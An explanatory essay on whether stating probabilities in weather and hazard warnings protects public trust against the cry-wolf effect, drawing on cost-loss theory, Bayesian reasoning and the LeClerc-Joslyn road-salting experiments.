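# Probabilistic warnings as protection against the cry-wolf effect

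## False alarms, trust and the two ways of warning

A probabilistic warning gives the numerical chance of a harmful event, such as a 30% chance of ice on the roads tonight. A binary alert is either on or off. Public warnings have mostly been binary. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, notes that the US National Weather Service has included the probability of rain in its forecasts since 1965. But according to the National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006), most forecasts for the American public still had little or no useful information about uncertainty.

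The main worry about binary alerts is how people respond after one turns out wrong. The cry-wolf effect is a loss of trust in a warning source, or a weaker response to it, caused by earlier false alarms. It is named after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stop answering his cries just before a real wolf arrives. Warning fatigue is a broader decline in attention, which may come from the number of warnings even when most are right. Researchers disagree about how strong the cry-wolf effect is outside the laboratory, and it may depend on how often the alarms are false. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones, and adds that people who understand why an alarm was false will usually respond to the next one as before.

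A stated probability looks like a remedy, since a forecaster who gave a 30% chance never claimed that the event would come.

### One forecast in three wordings

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of freezing temperatures tonight, and a town's road manager has to decide whether to send out the salt trucks. The forecaster can issue a binary alert ("Freeze warning tonight") or a recommendation to act or not to act ("Salt the roads tonight"). She can also give the probability ("There is a 30% chance of freezing tonight"), with or without a recommendation. The temperature never drops below 35°F that night.

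A manager who read the alert expected ice and got none, so to him the forecast was wrong. A manager who read the recommendation may feel that he paid for salt on bad advice, although the forecaster meant only that salting was the better bet. A manager who read "30%" has less reason to complain. LeClerc writes that "a probabilistic prediction cannot be wrong, per se", and seven in ten nights with that forecast should stay above freezing.

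That comfort depends on the manager taking the number at face value. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a story on the Effective Altruism Forum, the villagers run out, find no wolf, and conclude that the boy is an alarmist who said there was one. The same reaction can be less foolish. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, point out that a probability implies a best action for anyone who knows their own costs. Someone who acted on the number and then saw nothing happen can also count that as a false alarm, and suspect that the true chance was lower than the forecaster claimed.

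Forecasts that give a number without a probability can also fail by understating the danger. Before the 1997 flood in Grand Forks, North Dakota, the Weather Service issued its outlooks as two fixed river levels. Residents generally did not realise that the water could go much higher, and the forecasts stayed several feet too low until a few days before the crest. Many people blamed the forecasters. The National Research Council cites an analysis which found that the crest was within the error expected of such a forecast, but nobody had told the town how large that error was.

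### Counting false alarms

A false alarm is a warning after which the event does not occur. A miss is an event that occurs without a warning. The other outcomes are hits, where the event follows a warning, and correct negatives, where there is no warning and no event. The online guide to forecast verification by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, illustrates all four with an invented year of daily rain forecasts.

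| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast | 82 hits | 38 false alarms | 120 |
| No rain forecast | 23 misses | 222 correct negatives | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were not followed by an event, here 38 out of 120, or 0.32. The false alarm rate is the share of uneventful days that had a warning, here 38 out of 260, or 0.15. The gap becomes very large for rare events. If a town has five tornado days a year and its forecaster warns on twenty days, including all five, her false alarm ratio is 15 out of 20, or 0.75, while her false alarm rate is 15 out of 360, or about 0.04. She correctly gave no warning on about 96% of the quiet days, but people in the town remember that three in four warnings were false, so the ratio is the figure that matters for the cry-wolf effect.

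Published papers often confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. In a 2009 *Corrigendum* in *Weather and Forecasting*, a group of researchers admitted that they had written "rate" where they meant "ratio". They also surveyed 26 articles from American Meteorological Society journals that used the terms, and found that 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

Neither figure applies directly to a probability, because somebody must first decide whether 30% is high enough to count as a warning before a 30% forecast can be a hit or a false alarm. The proper test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. An evaluator collects all the nights on which the forecaster said about 30%, checks whether about 30% of them froze, and does the same for the other probabilities. The need for many forecasts is a weakness of probabilistic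 warnings as a way to keep trust, because the public rarely sees the combined results but can easily see that last night's predicted freeze did not come.

### When a false alarm is the right call

If acting on a warning costs C and being caught unprepared causes a loss of L, then doing nothing costs p × L on average, where p is the probability of the event. Acting is cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L, which forecasters call the cost-loss ratio.

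In the road-salting experiment of LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), salting cost $1,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000. The cost-loss ratio is 20%, so salting is cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%. Over ten nights with a 30% chance of freezing, salting every night costs $10,000, while never salting costs $15,000 on average. Salting is the right choice on all ten nights, but on about seven of them the roads won't freeze and the money will seem wasted.

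Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the same reasoning to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They put the villagers' cost of responding at $60 (six people for an hour at $10) and the likely loss at $600 (three sheep at $200 each). The boy should then cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of one is more than 10%, and up to 90% of his cries could be false alarms even if his probabilities were perfectly calibrated. The villagers stopped responding at a false-alarm rate of around 67%, well below that limit.

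This is why it helps to judge decisions apart from their outcomes. Decision quality is the expected payoff of a choice given the true probabilities. Salting at a 30% chance of ice is a good decision even if the night stays warm, and salting at 10% is a poor one even if the roads freeze. Compliance, meaning how far people do what a warning advises, is a separate matter, because people can comply with bad advice. If an adviser recommends salt only above 40%, a manager who complies perfectly will lose money, on average, on nights when the chance is between 20% and 40%.

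A binary alert also has to use one threshold for everybody. Bolton and Katok ran a laboratory game in which the loss was always 100 tokens, but protection cost some players 25 and others 75. On a 50% forecast, the first group should buy protection and the second should not, so no single alert could be right for both. A probability lets each user decide by comparing it with their own ratio of protection cost to loss.

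Roulston and Smith went on to ask what a forecaster should do if false alarms really do reduce compliance. They assumed that the share of people who obey, q, rises with the threshold t at which she issues warnings, since a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms. In their simplest case q equals t, the forecasts are calibrated, and all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common. With c as the cost-loss ratio, the average cost per unit of loss is

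J = 1/2 + q × c × (1 − t) − q × (1 − t²)/2

The 1/2 is the average cost if nobody ever acts, the middle term is what people spend on protection, and the last term is the loss that protection prevents. If everybody always obeyed (q = 1), the best threshold would be c, as in the ordinary rule. Setting q equal to t and minimising J gives a much higher threshold, which for salting, where c is 0.2, is 60% instead of 20%. Warning at 20% would cost $900 a night with full obedience but $2,180 with the assumed cry-wolf effect. Raising the threshold to 60% reduces the $2,180 only to $1,780.

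The exact figure means little because it comes from an assumed curve, and Roulston and Smith say the real relation between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. The dilemma does not depend on the curve, though. A forecaster who raises her threshold to protect her credibility issues no warning on some nights when she knows salting would be worth the cost. If she publishes the probability instead, she doesn't have to guess her users' costs or how many false alarms they will tolerate.

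There is a case against including probabilities in warnings, especially when people have only minutes to react. The National Research Council cites research suggesting that people act on clear, consistent messages with a specific instruction, and it worries that adding uncertainty to a tornado warning could confuse the message and delay life-saving action. But it also observes that people who have experienced false alarms already discount new warnings by their own estimate, which may be badly wrong. So when forecasters don't give a probability, people often make up their own.

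### Trust in competence and trust in motives

Psychologists distinguish between trust in a forecaster's competence, which people lose when they decide she is not very good at forecasting, and trust in her motives, which they lose when they decide she is exaggerating on purpose. Trust in competence depends on her past accuracy, and trust in motives depends on whether listeners think she shares their values.

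Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested whether the two kinds of trust work separately. They asked 152 students to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving and mining, with advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. One adviser's figures were typically within about 5% of the true risk and the other's within about 20%. The students saw the true answers for the first 16 activities, then judged 16 more without feedback. The researchers had also set each adviser's professed values to either match or differ from the student's own answers on a short questionnaire.

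Students' trust ratings for the more accurate of the two advisers averaged 0.55 to 0.57, where 0.5 meant equal trust in both. The weight they gave its advice averaged 0.58 to 0.61, so their behaviour reflected accuracy somewhat more than their ratings did. Shared values also raised trust, and the two effects did not interact, which is decent evidence that a good record and a perceived good motive each help on their own. However, the advice in this study erred equally in both directions, so students had no reason to suspect an adviser of scaremongering. False alarms invite that suspicion because they all err on the same side.

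A stated probability might help listeners trust both the forecaster's competence and the forecaster's motives, because it gives them a record they can in principle check and shows the forecaster admitting doubt. But listeners might also see it as a way to avoid ever being wrong, which would damage their trust in the forecaster's motives but not in their competence.

### Higher trust and a protective effect

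Two claims about stated probabilities are easy to run together. One is that people trust a source more when it gives probabilities. The other is that each false alarm then costs the source less trust, which is a protective effect. Either could be true without the other. In a simple form,

T = a + b × S − k × F + d × (S × F)

T is trust, F is the number of false alarms so far, and S is 1 if the source states a probability and 0 otherwise. For a binary source, a is trust before any false alarm and k is the trust lost with each one. If sources that state probabilities are trusted more overall, b is positive. If stating a probability has a protective effect, d is positive, and trust falls more slowly as false alarms accumulate.

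Probabilistic warnings protect against the cry-wolf effect if each false alarm reduces trust in them less than it reduces trust in binary warnings. Suppose trust in a binary source starts at 4 on a six-point scale and falls by 0.2 with every false alarm, reaching 2 after ten. If trust in a probabilistic source starts at 4.5 and also falls by 0.2 each time, it ends at 2.5. People trust that source more throughout, but it has no protection. A protected source might start at 4 and lose only 0.1 each time, ending at 3. A researcher who measured trust only after the tenth false alarm would find the probabilistic source ahead in both cases and could not tell why. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring trust at two or more levels of false alarms for each type of warning and comparing the drops. A probabilistic source could also start lower, at 3.5, because it sounds uncertain, lose 0.1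 each time, and overtake the binary source only after the fifth false alarm.

The same test applies to compliance, but compliance figures are hard to interpret without also measuring decision quality. A manager may fully believe a 10% forecast and still leave the trucks where they are. If stated probabilities lead people to act less often on low risks, that can be good judgement and need not reflect a loss of trust.

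Laboratory experiments are well suited to testing whether probabilistic warnings protect trust, because researchers can assign people at random to different warnings and set the number of false alarms, so a difference between the groups has a clear cause. But the experiments are not very realistic. Bolton and Katok's volunteers played 100 rounds in about 45 minutes for an average of $17, whereas people deciding whether to leave home ahead of a hurricane may be doing so years after the last one. Field studies observe people facing real threats, but places with many false alarms also differ from places with few in other ways. Where all the warnings were binary, a field study can detect a cry-wolf effect but can't show whether a number would have reduced it. Services that already publish probabilities can show whether their figures are calibrated and whether the public keeps using them. To show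 that the numbers protected trust, they would need a comparable public that got plain alerts for the same events.

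## What theory predicts about a stated probability that is not followed by the event

In theory, a non-event should damage trust in a stated probability less than trust in an alert, for two reasons. First, a forecaster who issues alerts has to choose a single threshold for people with different stakes, so some people get false alarms about risks too small for them to act on. Second, a non-event is much stronger evidence against "it will happen" than against "there is a 20% chance". Both arguments assume that people use numbers roughly as a statistician would, which psychologists have good reasons to doubt.

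### One alert for users with different costs

*Probabilistic Solar Wind Forecasting Using Large Ensembles of Near‐Sun Conditions* (Owens and Riley, 2017) shows how a single threshold affects a range of users. In its invented example, an operator can put a satellite into safe mode whenever the solar wind, the stream of particles from the Sun, is likely to exceed 550 km per second. The wind exceeds that speed in six of sixteen periods. A yes-or-no forecaster warns six times, with two false alarms and two misses. A second forecaster gives a probability for each period, and the operator acts whenever that probability is above the cost-loss ratio. The table gives the total cost over the sixteen periods, as a multiple of the loss from one unprotected event.

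| Cost-loss ratio | Always act or never act, whichever is cheaper | Yes-or-no forecast | Probability forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 |

The yes-or-no forecast helps only operators whose protection costs are moderate. If protection is cheap, the two misses cost more than staying in safe mode the whole time. If it is expensive, the operator would do better to ignore the forecasts. Some of what looks like a cry-wolf effect may therefore be a fair complaint from people for whom the warning threshold was wrong.

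Owens and Riley also compared real forecasts for 1996 to 2016. Their probabilities came from 576 runs of a simple model with slightly different starting conditions, and the yes-or-no forecasts came from one run of a more detailed model. The probabilities were at least as valuable in every case they tried, and the gain was largest where protection was expensive, which is where false alarms do the most harm. Part of the gain came from better forecasting, since the median of the 576 runs had a typical error of 107 km per second, against 123 for the single run. They also caution that a forecaster who hedges by giving much the same probability to every outcome is of little use to people with very low or very high cost-loss ratios.

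Forecasters can narrow the gap between users without publishing numbers by issuing several levels of alert, as the UK Met Office does with green, yellow, amber and red. In *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016) assigned a loss to every combination of colour and outcome, then chose the colour with the smallest expected loss. For winter rainfall in Devon, this rule gave a generic user more high-level warnings than the tool that Met Office forecasters used for a first guess. They conclude that the tool may not suit especially risk-averse people. The result depends on losses that the researchers chose, but anyone who sets warning levels has to decide whose losses count.

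### How strongly ten non-events count against a source

Suppose a listener is unsure whether a source is calibrated, so that an event it gives a 20% chance does have a 20% chance, or is warning about something that never happens. Ten independent 20% warnings then pass without an event.

If a calibrated source states a probability p ten times, the chance that the event never follows is (1 − p)^10. If the event can't happen, that chance is 1. By Bayes' rule, ten non-events therefore multiply the odds against the source by 1/(1 − p)^10. For a source that said 20%, (1 − 0.2)^10 is 0.107, so the odds against it grow about ninefold. This factor depends strongly on p.

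| Stated probability | Odds against the source after one non-event | After ten non-events | Non-events needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 299 |
| 5% | 1.05 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 59 |
| 20% | 1.25 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 14 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 5 |
| 80% | 5 to 1 | about 10 million to 1 | 2 |

These factors multiply the listener's initial odds that the source is calibrated. A listener who began 90% sure would be 84% sure after ten failures at 5%, and 49% sure after ten failures at 20%. After ten failures at 80%, the listener's probability would be about one in a million.

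A cry-wolf effect can therefore be rational. In Roulston and Smith's version of the fable, the villagers should run out whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Suppose they start out 90% sure that they can trust the boy. If he says 20% each time and no wolf comes, they should answer the first ten cries and ignore the eleventh, because by then their own estimate of the chance of a wolf has dropped just below 10%. If he says 80% each time, they should ignore the fourth. Trust still falls when warnings state a probability, but it falls more slowly when that probability is low.

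A binary alert's row in the table depends on how often the listener expects alerts to come true. A few people take "there is a wolf" literally, as a claim of 100%, which a single non-event disproves. A listener who assumes that alerts come true eight times in ten belongs in the 80% row, and one who has learned that they come true one time in five belongs in the 20% row. Hearing "20%" instead of the alert would give the last listener no protection against the cry-wolf effect. By this argument, stated probabilities should protect strongly when people overestimate how reliable alerts are, and not at all once people know the false alarm ratio.

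A reader's comment under *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* makes a related distinction between two boys. One tells the village each day that there is a 5% chance of a wolf that evening, and the other shouts "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance is above 5%. Villagers who panic at the first boy's forecast have misunderstood it. Those who tune out the second boy are like people who ignore an oversensitive car alarm.

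The arithmetic makes two assumptions that often fail in practice. The first is that the warnings are independent. If all ten came from the same faulty model, or concerned the same storm, they might amount to little more than one failure, which at 20% moves the odds by only 1.25 to 1. The second is that listeners who doubt the source think the danger doesn't exist. More often, they suspect that the source exaggerates. If they suspect the true chance is 5% whenever the source says 20%, ten non-events favour their view by 5.6 to 1. But a single event favours the source by 4 to 1, so it can undo most of the damage.

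### Why low-probability warnings are hard to refute

Low stated probabilities protect a bad source as well as an honest one. A crank who announces a 5% chance of disaster with no evidence can go through 58 non-events in a row before the likelihood ratio against him reaches 20 to 1. If the suspicion is only that he states four times the true chance, reaching that ratio takes 78 non-events. The parable's moral is that many false alarms before a catastrophe are not strong evidence against it. That is correct at 5%, but a source with no evidence could make the same argument.

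People are just as slow to learn from experience that a small risk is real. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, calculate that if the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes a seizure in two of every 10,000 children, a doctor would have to give 3,466 injections for a 50% chance of seeing one case, and 23,024 for a 99% chance. A doctor who had given a thousand injections without a seizure would have learned almost nothing about whether the published figure was right.

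Listeners can judge a source faster if it issues many separate warnings. If it gave a hundred independent 5% warnings in a year and nothing happened, the odds would move against it by about 170 to 1. It also helps if the source sometimes gives high probabilities, which are easy to check. A forecaster who always says 5% might be calibrated while telling people nothing beyond the average frequency of the event. Warnings of a single unprecedented catastrophe, including those that some people give about AI, don't come with a series of similar cases, so listeners have to judge them mostly on the reasoning behind the number.

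The harm from this slowness depends on the listener's cost-loss ratio. A road manager with a ratio of 20% would never act on a 5% forecast, so he loses nothing if it is worthless. People who can protect themselves cheaply against a disaster are more exposed. Someone with a ratio of 1% who acted on all 59 false warnings would have spent a little over half of what the disaster itself would have cost. That spending would have been well worth it if the 5% forecasts had been correct.

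### Raising the threshold or publishing the probability

Listeners can have good reason to discount alerts before any has failed. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models an authority that receives an imperfect signal of a threat and an evacuee who sees only whether it orders an evacuation. To illustrate the paper's formula, suppose that a threat is present 10% of the time and that the signal is right 90% of the time. If the authority orders an evacuation only when the signal shows a threat, an order implies a 50% chance of real danger. If it also orders one half the time when the signal shows no threat, the chance drops to 16%. If it always orders an evacuation, the chance is 10%. An evacuee who leaves only when the chance of danger is at least 20% would therefore obey only the first of these authorities.

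Public intolerance of false alarms gives a forecaster another reason to issue few alerts. In Roulston and Smith's simplest case, where compliance equals the warning threshold, the best threshold stays at about 58% even when protection costs almost nothing. The Met Office was then using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. Cost-loss ratios for severe weather are often low, so ordinary cost-loss reasoning can't easily justify such a high threshold, but the public's intolerance of false alarms might.

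Roulston and Smith also worked out a more general version, in which the fraction of people who comply equals the warning threshold raised to a power λ. When λ is zero, everyone complies whatever the threshold, and a larger λ means less patience with false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 1% and a fairly patient public (λ = 0.2), about 40% of people would comply if the threshold were 1%, and about 79% if it were 30%. If all forecast probabilities are about equally common, 30% is close to the best threshold, and its average cost is less than half that of a 1% threshold.

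The gain is much smaller for disasters. Roulston and Smith find that the best threshold saves less than 5% when events are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. Such people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which forecasters can hardly ever give for rare events. In the 1% example, raising the threshold would also leave about 9% of events without an alert, because the forecaster had put their chance between 1% and 30%.

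Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, simulated a thousand years of river levels in a community whose readiness depends partly on its memory of past floods and partly on its trust in the warnings. In their standard version, trust rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a miss. Even when protection was free, the forecaster did best with a fairly high warning threshold, because each false alarm left people less prepared for the next flood. The choice of threshold mattered most where floods were infrequent, since the community had few chances to regain its trust. The researchers acknowledge that their trust equation is simple and that data do not fully support it.

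In that equation, a false alarm reduces trust by the same amount whether the forecaster gave a flood a 35% or a 95% chance. This is reasonable for people who hear only the alert. A Bayesian who heard the probability would count the failed 35% forecast against the source by about 1.5 to 1, and the failed 95% forecast by 20 to 1. Publishing the number could therefore slow the loss of trust in the simulation without the forecaster having to keep quiet about moderate risks.

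Roulston and Smith conclude that forecasters should issue only probabilities unless they are prepared to defend their assumptions about users. Their argument about who should make the decision is good, but it doesn't establish that people will respond better to probabilities. Their formula ties compliance to the threshold for issuing an alert, and a forecaster who publishes every probability has no such threshold. They suggest in a footnote that compliance will improve once people understand that even perfect probability forecasts produce false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn later tested the effect of fewer false alarms in their road-salting experiments.

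### Small numbers and uneventful experience

People may not understand a stated probability. Bolton and Katok note that people have a limited ability to process numerical risks, and that in earlier studies probabilities improved decisions, but by less than they could have. Someone who hears "5%" may take it as "no". Roulston and Smith cite research on insurance showing that people are often unwilling to protect themselves against improbable disasters, even very large ones. If people treat low probabilities this way, the source may keep its reputation through a long run of non-events because nobody was acting on its warnings. An event would then damage that reputation. A Bayesian who had suspected that the danger was imaginary would see the source vindicated, but a listener who had heard "no" would call it a miss.

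Other evidence supports the opposite prediction. When researchers describe a gamble in full, people tend to choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are. In an example from Hertwig and Wulff, people choose between losing 3 for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read this description accept the certain loss, but most who learn about the options by trying them repeatedly choose the gamble, as if the large loss were less likely than it is. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. For probabilities of 5% or less, it averages 13.3 percentage points in Hertwig and Wulff's summary of many such choices.

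A town that hears a "5%" warning for the first time has only a description of the risk, and may overreact. After thirty nights without the event, it also has experience, and may treat the risk as if it had gone away. Hertwig and Wulff conclude that when people have both a description and their own experience, experience often has more influence on their choices. They cite an analysis of 14 well-known quirks in how people choose between described gambles. Most of these disappeared or reversed after people made a few choices with feedback, even though the full description was still available.

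Discounting a warning can feel reasonable to the people who live below Vesuvius. Nearly 800,000 of them live in the zone of greatest danger, and the last eruption was in 1944. Someone who has lived there for twenty years can justifiably be more than 99.9% sure that tomorrow will be quiet too, but that confidence has little bearing on the volcanologists' warning. Twenty quiet years would be only about 1.2 times as likely if there were no chance of an eruption as they would be if the chance were 1% a year.

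Bad experiences can have the opposite effect. Someone hurt by a rare event may avoid the risk for a long time afterwards, which psychologists call the hot-stove effect. This caution can fade. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which young drivers drove more carefully for at least two months after a severe collision. In the third month they took more risks again, though still fewer than before the crash.

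Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*, tested whether safe experience weakens the effect of a stated probability. Participants chose 100 times between a button that paid 10 cents and one that paid 13 cents but carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. One group read a warning with that probability before starting. The other read it after 50 rounds and was told it had been true from the start. By round 51 both groups knew the same odds, and in the second experiment both had also seen the results of both buttons throughout, so a Bayesian would behave the same way in either group from then on. The late-warning group chose the risky button in 80% of the remaining rounds, against 53% for the early-warning group. In the third experiment, where any loss was postponed until the end so that nobody saw one during play, the figures were 71% and 46%.

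Fifty safe rounds are weak evidence against a 1-in-1,000 risk. They shift the odds by a factor of only about 1.05, so the difference is far larger than the experience could justify. The late group may still have believed the warning, because the risky button paid more on average, at about 11.5 cents a round, and was the better bet for anyone who could tolerate the possible loss. Barron and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the greater weight people give a warning that comes first, and the rest to habit. Because both groups read the same probability, the experiments can't show whether a warning without one would have lost its effect faster.

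## The road-salting experiments on false alarms and stated probabilities

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington used a computer game about salting roads to compare warnings with and without a stated probability. LeClerc describes the experiments in his doctoral thesis, and the two published the one on false alarms in 2015. Students made clearly better decisions when they were told the probability of a freeze, and their trust was a little higher. There is no sign that stating the probability slowed the loss of trust as false alarms became more common, but the experiment was too small to rule out such an effect.

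### How the game works

The road-salting game comes from *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*, by Roulston, Bolton and colleagues. Players in that study made better decisions when the temperature forecast included its uncertainty. Each player runs a company contracted to keep a town's roads free of ice, and each turn is one winter night.

The player reads a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, such as 35°F. Depending on the group, the screen may also show a recommendation to salt or not to salt, the chance of a freeze, or both. The player rates how much he trusts the forecast to help him decide, then chooses whether to salt the roads. Salting costs $1,000. Leaving the roads bare costs nothing if the temperature stays above 32°F, but brings a large fine if it doesn't. The player then enters his own guess at the low and sees the actual temperature.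 After every 30 nights, he rates how much he trusted the forecasts over that month.

LeClerc took the forecasts from winter records for two cities in Washington State. He turned each forecast into a bell curve of possible temperatures and drew the night's actual temperature at random from that curve, so the probabilities were well calibrated. Players who finished with enough virtual money received a few real dollars.

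To measure decision quality, he charged each player $1,000 for every night they salted. For every night they didn't, he charged the fine multiplied by the chance of a freeze.

### Four levels of false alarms

The 2015 experiment grew out of an earlier version of the game, in which a program called the Decision Support Aid recommended salting whenever that was cheaper on average. This was the best possible advice, but students who received it did no better than students who saw only the temperature, and on average they abandoned it after three nights. LeClerc suspected a cry-wolf effect, because in the first 60 nights he had prepared, the program recommended salt 42 times and the roads stayed above freezing on 25 of those nights.

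To test this, he recruited 388 psychology students, with an average age of 19, and analysed the results of 354 of them. They played 60 nights with a fine of $5,000, which put the cost-loss ratio at 20%. The program's threshold for recommending salt was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. At each threshold, one group saw the recommendation alone and another also saw the chance of a freeze. A ninth group saw only the temperature forecast. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights for every participant.

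| Program recommends salt from | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Misses | Cost of always obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0.68 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 0.64 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 0.53 | 11 | $70,000 |

Raising the threshold from 10% to 40% removed four-fifths of the false alarms, but the false alarm ratio fell only from 0.68 to 0.53. The chance of a freeze never exceeded 51%, so at least about half of the program's recommendations were bound to look unnecessary at any threshold. The higher thresholds also produced misses, and each miss cost a student who followed the advice $5,000. Any difference between the four levels could therefore come from fewer false alarms, more misses, or both.

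### Better decisions, and slightly more trust

The next table gives the average results for each group. Cost is the expected cost per night, so lower is better. Trust is the average of the two monthly ratings, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("completely"). For compliance, LeClerc compared how often students did what the program advised with how often students who never saw the advice made the same choice. A score of 1 means that the advice made no difference.

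| Program recommends salt from | Cost, advice only | Cost, advice and probability | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,084 | $1,028 | 2.29 | 2.38 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | $1,050 | $991 | 2.42 | 2.83 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | $1,033 | $994 | 2.69 | 2.77 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | $1,042 | $997 | 2.57 | 2.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

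Students who saw only the temperature had an average cost of $1,084 and a trust rating of 2.37.

Students who saw the probability made better decisions at every threshold, by about $50 a night on average. This effect is large for such experiments and very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect on trust was smaller, and the statistical evidence for it is much weaker. Averaged over the four thresholds, seeing the probability raised trust from 2.49 to 2.74, about a quarter of the typical spread between students.

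Even with probabilities, the students' decisions were not very good. Salting every night would have cost $1,000, and the lowest achievable cost was $920. All four groups given only advice had costs above $1,000, and the three best groups given probabilities had costs less than $10 below it.

There was also a cry-wolf effect. Across the groups with and without probabilities, trust was 2.33 at the 10% threshold, where the program recommended salt most freely, and 2.63, 2.74 and 2.76 at the three higher thresholds. Decisions were also worst at 10%. LeClerc believed that no controlled experiment on weather decisions had produced this effect before. The effect wasn't dramatic, and in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), a news report on the study, the researchers call false alarms "a subtle contributing factor to noncompliance with weather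 warnings".

Students followed the advice most at the 20% and 30% thresholds, and the advice had no influence at 40%. The students in the 40% groups did much better by ignoring it, because following it exactly would have cost an average of $1,138 a night. Yet they rated their trust in the forecasts as highly as anyone did, so trust ratings are a poor guide to what people will do.

### Adding a probability or raising the threshold

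LeClerc and Joslyn emphasise the comparison between two ways of improving a warning. A forecaster worried about false alarms could raise the threshold for issuing advice, as Roulston and Smith's theory recommends, or keep the threshold and add the probability. Both changes start from the group that received only advice, with a 20% threshold.

Adding the probability cut the average cost by $59 a night and raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20, both statistically significant changes. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, but a gap that large would appear about 9% of the time by chance alone. Raising the threshold to 30% cut the cost by $16, raised trust by 0.27 and left compliance unchanged, but none of these results was significant.

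This is good evidence that a forecaster in this position should publish the probability. It is much weaker evidence about how far false alarms matter, because raising the threshold from 20% to 30% lowered the false alarm ratio only from 0.64 to 0.60, a difference few people would notice. The higher threshold also tripled the number of misses. If a forecaster could halve the false alarm ratio without adding any misses, for example by buying a better radar, the gain might be much larger than this experiment could detect.

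### Whether trust fell more slowly with probabilities

The gain in trust from stating the probability was 0.09 at the 10% threshold, 0.41 at 20%, 0.08 at 30% and 0.37 at 40%. If probabilities protected trust, the gain should have been largest at the 10% threshold, where false alarms were most common, but it was close to zero there.

Among students who saw only the advice, trust was 0.28 lower in the group with the most false alarms than in the group with the fewest (2.29 compared with 2.57). Among students who also saw the probability, it was 0.56 lower (2.38 compared with 2.94). Taken at face value, the drop in trust was twice as large with probabilities as without them.

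That difference is well within the range of chance. Each group had about 40 students, whose ratings typically varied by about one point, so each average is uncertain by about 0.15 and the difference between the two declines in trust is uncertain by about 0.3. The true protective effect could be moderately positive, zero or negative. Even if probabilities had protected trust completely, so that it didn't fall at all when false alarms became more common, an experimenter would need about 360 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, roughly nine times as many as took part. LeClerc reports that the probability raised trust on average and that the threshold affected trust, but he gives no test of whether the two effects interacted, which a claim of protection needs.

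Students' nightly ratings are a second source of evidence. On nights when they followed the program's advice, students who saw the probability rated the forecasts higher than those who did not, by 0.36, 0.33, 0.34 and 0.30 at the four thresholds. Trust fell as false alarms increased, but the gap between the groups barely changed. In the equation from the opening section, this pattern corresponds to a positive b and a d close to zero. The ratings suggest that showing the probability raised trust generally but gave little or no protection against the cry-wolf effect, although the averages may partly reflect which nights students chose to comply.

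The results for decision quality point weakly in the other direction. Stating the probability saved $56 and $59 a night at the two thresholds with the most false alarms, and $39 and $45 at the other two. A protective effect on decisions would produce this pattern, but again, chance could easily produce a gap this large.

The game was arguably unlikely to show that stated probabilities protect against the cry-wolf effect. According to the Bayesian argument, a stated probability stops helping once people know the false alarm ratio. The students saw the outcome every night, so those given only advice could learn within a few weeks of play that most recommendations to salt would be unnecessary.

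The program also never announced a freeze. Its recommendations came with a temperature forecast between 32°F and 37°F, so a typical student read that the low would be 35°F and that salting was advisable. A student who salted and then saw 36°F might well have felt the money was wasted, but the program hadn't predicted ice. A false alarm after a plain "freeze warning" might have reduced trust in the source more, and there would then have been a larger loss for a probability to prevent.

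The students who saw probabilities seem to have let the advice affect their judgment of them. All four of these groups saw the same 60 probabilities, followed by the same 60 temperatures, and only the recommendations differed. Students who judged the probabilities only by the temperatures that followed would have trusted them equally at every threshold, but trust was lowest where the program recommended salt on 56 of the 60 nights. This suggests that a forecaster who adds a probability to overcautious advice may still lose trust because of the advice.

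### How reliable the general gain in trust is

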